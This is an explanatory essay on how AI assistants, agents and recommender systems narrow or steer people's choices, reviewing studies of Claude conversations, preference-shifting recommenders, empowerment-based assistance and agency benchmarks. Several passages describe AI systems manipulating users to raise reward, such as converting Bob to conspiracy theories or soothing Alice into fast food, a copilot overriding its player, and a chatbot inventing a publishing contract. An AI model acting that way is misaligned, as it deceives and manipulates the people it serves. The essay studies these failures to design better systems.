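People can ask an AI assistant for exactly what they want, including to have a decision made for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects them, using 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, when the paper appeared.

They call a person disempowered to the extent that she believes false things, makes value judgements that aren't really her own, or acts against her values. Their definition concerns something closer to autonomy than to empowerment in the machine learning sense. Following advice doesn't in itself count as disempowerment, just as a child can act autonomously when she endorses her mother's choice.

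Researchers can't see a user's values in a transcript, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small AI model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

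Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude could seriously distort someone's beliefs, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). In some of the worst cases, users asked what to say to a romantic partner, apparently sent Claude's replies word for word, and then came back for the next message.

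Sharma and colleagues also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than of conversations in general. Where there were signs of actual harm, approval was well below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

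This seems to fit the prediction that people are content with a choice until they learn what is wrong with it. But the ratings come only from users who choose to give them, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that asked them to answer the question themselves. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer rather than a short-term preference that people would later regret.

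Some users who had sent messages written by Claude said afterwards that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. This regret seems to fit the freedom hypothesis, but the results hypothesis would also explain it, because many of the messages had led to rejection or an argument. People whose messages worked but who still wished they had written them themselves would help distinguish the two hypotheses, but they have little reason to go back and tell Claude.

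An assistant can also narrow a person's options before she makes any decision. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that when AI systems rank careers or assess who suits them, a person may pick freely from the results without having worked out what she wants from her life, and so end up in a future that looks like her own choice. Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong whose chatbot praised his poems, invented a publishing contract and sent him to meet an agent who didn't exist. Because the chatbot deceived him, his case doesn't show that honest career advice has the same effect. Parents and teachers also make some careers look more realistic than others, so researchers would need to compare people who get advice from an assistant with people who get it elsewhere.

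### Letting an agent act

An AI agent can act for a user, for example by sending a message as well as drafting it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that new users of the company's coding agent let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

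People therefore seem willing to give up approving every step as long as they can intervene. Similarly, in the German experiment, many participants accepted a coin toss that someone else had singled out, though they were free to reject it. The results hypothesis can also explain the pattern, because experienced users are better at telling when the agent is about to go wrong. Experienced users also aren't a random sample, since people who disliked delegating to the agent may have stopped using it.

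Some people may delegate because they don't want to be the one who decides. Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could instead give a machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, fewer than one in five asked for full honesty. Delegating let them profit from a lie without telling it themselves. They may have found it easier not to make the choice directly, like the people who preferred to let fate decide which sick child would get the bone marrow.

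Delegating to an AI agent also doesn't free a user from menus that other people design. Amine Allouah and colleagues (2025) sent AI shopping agents to a mock online store and moved the products around the page. The agents' purchases depended heavily on where a product appeared, and different models favoured different positions. A shop may therefore still steer a shopper who uses an agent to avoid its influence. If the agent shows her only what it bought, she also can't see which products it passed over.

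## What a system that sets users' options should aim for

Developers of a feed or an assistant have to decide what counts as success, because they adjust the software to produce more of whatever they measure. Suppose a reading assistant picks five books a month from a large library for Clara, who mostly reads thrillers but says she would like to read more history. The table shows four aims its developers could choose, and how the assistant could meet each one without helping Clara much.

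| Aim | What the developers measure | How the assistant could still fail Clara |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction or engagement | Her ratings, or how long she reads | Hook her on a series she wishes she had never started |
| Her preferences, with limited influence on them | How well the books suit tastes the assistant didn't create | Give her thrillers for ever |
| What she can bring about | How many different results her actions can reliably produce | Fill the list with books nobody would want |
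| The terms of choice | Whether she can see how it picked the books, look beyond them, and leave | Provide controls she will never find |

### Satisfaction and engagement

Ratings and reading time are easy to collect and somewhat informative, since a reader who hates her books will probably say so. But the assistant can raise both by changing Clara instead of finding her better books.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of a recommender that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob doesn't want them, so the first one scores −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each later one at 100. Over three recommendations, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they happen will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

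Developers could make the system plan less far ahead. If it considers only the next recommendation, it gains nothing by converting Bob, but it will choose clickbait, which gets a click now and loses his trust later. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait. However, a system that plans further ahead can gain by converting Bob, and Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning horizon is sure to remove every incentive to influence people.

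Asking people later how satisfied they are doesn't solve the problem either. In another of their examples, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If developers reward the assistant for her eventual satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating fast food and is truly satisfied, although this outcome might have horrified her at the start.

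The assistant might also raise Clara's ratings by giving her a false choice, such as a "more history" slider that does nothing. The evidence suggests that this wouldn't work reliably, since a fake slider pleased people in one experiment but made almost no difference in a larger one. More seriously, people can be satisfied because they don't know what has gone wrong. Claude's users gave above-average approval to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

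### Limiting influence on preferences

Developers could instead try to satisfy Clara's preferences while penalising the assistant for changing them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to do this before any real person uses a new recommender:

1. Developers train a model on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people picked. The model learns to estimate people's preferences and how they change.
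2. They try the new recommender on simulated users. The model predicts each choice and the preferences that follow.
3. They also simulate a recommender that shows items at random, as a rough substitute for having no recommender.
4. They score each item a simulated user picks in three ways: by her preferences at that moment, by the preferences she started with, and by those she would have had with random recommendations. They then train the new recommender to maximise the total.

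The last two scores are the penalty. If the assistant gets Clara hooked on something she would otherwise have disliked, it gains on the first score and loses on the other two. The table shows the average scores in a simulation, and the totals differ slightly because of rounding.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Preferences with random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
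| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans further ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step ahead, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Plans further ahead, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalty reduced engagement, the first score in the table, by about 30% for the recommender that planned further ahead. The higher total is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers trained the penalised recommenders to maximise it. More encouragingly, the penalty also raised the total from 3.36 to 15.52 for a recommender trained only on the model's estimates of how users behave.

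However, all the users were simulated, and Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a recommender could gain by shifting people's preferences. The results therefore don't show how often real recommenders do this. The penalty also applies whether a recommender manipulates users or educates them. Clara has asked for more history, so she wants her tastes to change, and an assistant that protected her old ones would let her down.

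### Why no set of preferences is neutral

Carroll and colleagues (2024) compared eight ways to decide which preferences a system should satisfy when preferences change, and found a flaw in each.

| Preferences the system satisfies | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | It steers her towards tastes that are easy to satisfy |
| Those she ends up with | Any influence is acceptable if she is pleased at the end |
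| Those she started with | It holds her to them after she has changed her mind |
| Those she would have had without the system | It can't help her improve on them |
| Those at each moment, as long as the system doesn't alter how they develop | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Those she has now, looking only one step ahead | It may choose clickbait |
| One set that somebody has judged to be correct | Somebody has to make that judgement |
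| Every set she could come to have, none of which may do worse than if the system did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option that qualifies |

A system that follows users' starting preferences can harm them, though this may look like the safest choice. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his starting preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

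We can't decide which preferences should count from the numbers alone. Carroll and colleagues point out that Bob's case can look different if we keep the numbers and change the story. Suppose Clara would rate her first serious history book at −100, then come to love the subject and rate every later one at 100. Many people would be glad to have been pushed to read that first book.

Leaving people alone isn't neutral either. Without the assistant, Clara might choose from a bookshop's front table, which somebody else arranged. Her preferences could also have adapted to the options available there. Choosing can change what people like, so even random recommendations may influence her tastes.

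Kanwal and Tran therefore argue that developers should govern how preferences form instead of trying to satisfy a fixed set. They want changes in preferences to be ones that people endorse on reflection, based on sound beliefs and not manipulation. They also distinguish short-term wants from goals, identity and values, which helps to describe Clara, who may want a thriller tonight and also want to be someone who reads history. But Alice's case is still a problem for this approach, because an assistant that can change what she wants may also change what she endorses.

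### What a person can bring about

The third aim avoids having to guess what Clara wants. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment, which measures how much control someone's actions give her over later states of the world. It builds on mutual information:

I(action; state) = H(state) − H(state | action)

Here H(state) is how uncertain we are about the later state, and H(state | action) is how uncertain we remain once we know what she did. Empowerment is the maximum of I over all the mixes of actions she might use. According to *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, she must also be able to sense the effects of her actions. A slider that does nothing would therefore add no empowerment, even if Clara enjoyed using it.

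If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states a person can reach. If Clara can end up with any one of four good books, her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the assistant adds four books in a language she can't read, it rises to log₂ 8 = 3 bits, although she has gained nothing worth reading. Ranking menus by size has the same fault. It puts three mediocre hospitals above one good one, but few people in the hospital survey preferred the three.

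Empowerment improves on counting options in one way, because it counts the different results a person can bring about. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that opens doors for someone. The robot doesn't increase her empowerment by opening a door too small for her, or a second door to a place she can already reach.

Du and colleagues first tested the idea on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. When blocks surrounded her on all four sides, an assistant that increased her empowerment always helped her reach her goal, in an average of 4.8 steps. An assistant that instead tried to infer her goal, treating every square as possible, succeeded only half the time, partly because it could put a block on the goal by mistake. When it had only two possible goals to consider, including the right one, it always succeeded, in an average of 2.57 steps. So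 an assistant that knows Clara wants history should probably use that information.

In a second test, 20 people tried to land a simulated spacecraft with help from a software copilot. Calculating empowerment would have taken too long, so the researchers rewarded the copilot for reaching states from which random moves led to widely varying positions. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot, compared with 17% when the copilot had no such reward. They said it made parts of the task easier, but their ratings of how much control they had were not clearly higher after the researchers corrected for the number of questions in the survey.

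When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A hovering craft can still go almost anywhere, but the player wanted to land. Clara's assistant could make the same mistake by discouraging her from starting a very long book because it would leave her less time for other books. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) gives the more serious example of a family that decides to have a child. The family will have fewer options for holidays, but nobody wants an assistant to hinder them.

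Myers and colleagues use a version of empowerment based on what people actually do. If Clara picks the four good books equally often and never touches the unreadable ones, her score stays at 2 bits. In three versions of a cooking game, an assistant that used this measure scored 21–40% higher than one that acted at random, while the method from Du and colleagues did worse than random in all three. The player being helped was a program trained to imitate people. Myers and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, higher empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the average reward people get. One of those conditions is that people's goals are spread evenly over all possible states, so the proof doesn't cover cases where some states are worthless to people.

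Measuring what people actually do has a drawback too. If Clara always picks the same book, her choice is fully predictable, so her score is zero no matter how many other books are available. The assistant could remove all the other books without lowering that score.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They trained it to continue a program only while the next code was easy to predict, then stop and let the programmer decide what comes next. Similarly, a reading assistant could order the next volume of a series but ask Clara what she wants when the series ends.

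Of the 18 programmers who tried the coding assistant, 14 thought they would enjoy using it more than a version without this training. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other version's. But it made about a third fewer suggestions, and they were about half as long, so the programmers may have preferred it because it interrupted them less, whether or not it gave them more control.

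*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that increasing one person's empowerment can also reduce someone else's. If Clara's assistant reserved every popular library book in case she wanted it, she would have more options and other borrowers would have fewer.

### The terms of choice

The fourth aim limits how an assistant may pursue the others. Clara should be able to find out how the assistant chose her five books, search the rest of the library, and take her reading history to another service. The assistant should also tell her if a publisher paid for a recommendation.

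Developers can measure this by asking users to do these things and counting how many succeed. European audits of social media feeds showed that checking only whether the controls exist isn't enough. Explanations can also be wrong, as some of TikTok's were.

There is little reason to expect these terms to make Clara much happier. Telling people about a default barely reduces its effect on their choices, and having a feed slider did not make people more satisfied if they ignored it. But people seem to value having the final say. For example, experienced users of a coding agent approved fewer steps but interrupted it more often.

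Good terms also make Clara's ratings more informative. If she understands how the assistant picks books, has looked at others, and could easily leave, a high rating is much better evidence that its choices suit her.

Some people want fewer decisions, and a page of explanations and filters gives them more. Clara may want a book on Friday without answering any questions. The system can allow this by letting her delegate the choice and take it back whenever she likes. Piumsomboon (2026), in *Self++*, proposes something similar for AI in virtual and augmented reality. The system suggests an action, and the user approves it and can reverse it later. The help would also change as the user's skills do, which might stop her from becoming dependent on it. Nobody has yet shown that this design works.

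Delegation that people can cancel at any moment won't help everyone. Alice asked her assistant to refuse her later requests because she expected to be tempted. If she can cancel that instruction as soon as she wants a burger, it is useless to her. One compromise would be to let her cancel it at any time but have the cancellation take effect the next day. Piumsomboon suggests a milder version, a calendar that asks people for confirmation before they override their planned rest days.

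### Tests and stated principles

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests how well 25 AI models support human agency, which it defines as a person's capacity to shape her future through deliberate action. One AI model wrote 500 user messages for each of six behaviours, and another graded the replies by deducting points for specific faults.

| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score |
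|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial information that the user left out | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, even at a cost | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false statement | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Helps the user work out an answer | 33.5% |
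| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to act as, say, the user's boyfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% |

The newest of these models date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current assistants. Four of the latest models scored 62–81% for asking clarifying questions, while 12 older ones scored below 10%. But newer models weren't always better. Claude models' scores for maintaining social boundaries fell from about 90% in version 3.5 to 12–24% in version 4.

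Each test is a single message, so the benchmark wouldn't detect an assistant that gradually narrowed Clara's reading over a year. None of the six behaviours covers whether an assistant explains how it made a list or helps the user look beyond it. The benchmark also penalises a model for making an important decision even when the user has asked it to, which conflicts with letting people delegate. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some users may prefer assistants with lower scores, and warn developers not to treat the scores as targets.

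OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. OpenAI publishes it partly so that people can understand and question how AI treats them. This discloses the general rules, but Clara can't learn from them why she got these five books.

Clara's own instructions can also conflict. If she asked for more history last month and wants another thriller today, the assistant can't decide which book to pick just by doing what she asks. An assistant that protected the terms of choice could offer her the thriller, remind her of what she said last month, and let her decide.
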